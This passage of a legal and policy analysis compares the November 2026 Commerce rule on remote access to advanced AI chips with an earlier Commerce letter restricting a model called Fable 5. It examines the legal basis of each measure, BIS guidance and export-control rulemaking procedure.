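In November Commerce published a rule on remote access, but it covered chips, not models. Chinese laboratories had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a license for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

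BIS had been moving in this direction for some time. Holland & Knight (2026) described BIS guidance from earlier in the year on chips for companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or "Country Group D:5" (China and other countries under a US arms embargo). BIS said these companies had needed licenses even before the AI Diffusion Rule, so its decision not to enforce that rule did not help them. It told "bona fide" data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. It did not define "bona fide", so even published guidance can leave companies unsure whether they qualify.

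The rule targets Chinese companies' use of computing power, a much narrower group than Lutnick's June letter, which covered every foreign person in the world, including Legion's developers in Canada. But the rule applies to the whole industry, while the letter bound only Anthropic. Operators can also read the rule, see whether their customers bring them under it, and plan accordingly. Anthropic's customers learned of the letter when they lost access to the product.

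Commerce could have acted quickly and still published a rule. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, which it usually invites afterwards. Since ECRA exempts BIS from the ordinary rulemaking procedures, the department could have tried issuing such a rule for AI models. Drafting it would have taken longer than an afternoon, and officials would have had to explain why it covered Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5.

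The rule also has a different legal basis. Advanced chips are physical goods that were already on BIS's control list, and shipping one to Malaysia is clearly an export. Commerce can therefore attach a condition to the chip about who may use it remotely, without claiming that a laboratory in Beijing imports anything when it rents computing time. This is consistent with BIS's 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not itself an export by the provider.

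That method would not have worked for Fable 5. Reddie points out that the weights of such models stay in the United States, so Commerce had no exported item to attach a condition to. To reach a customer in Toronto, it had to treat the use of the model as the export, which is the step Legion challenged. Commerce had an easier argument for chips and did not need that theory, so the November rule does not show a retreat from it.
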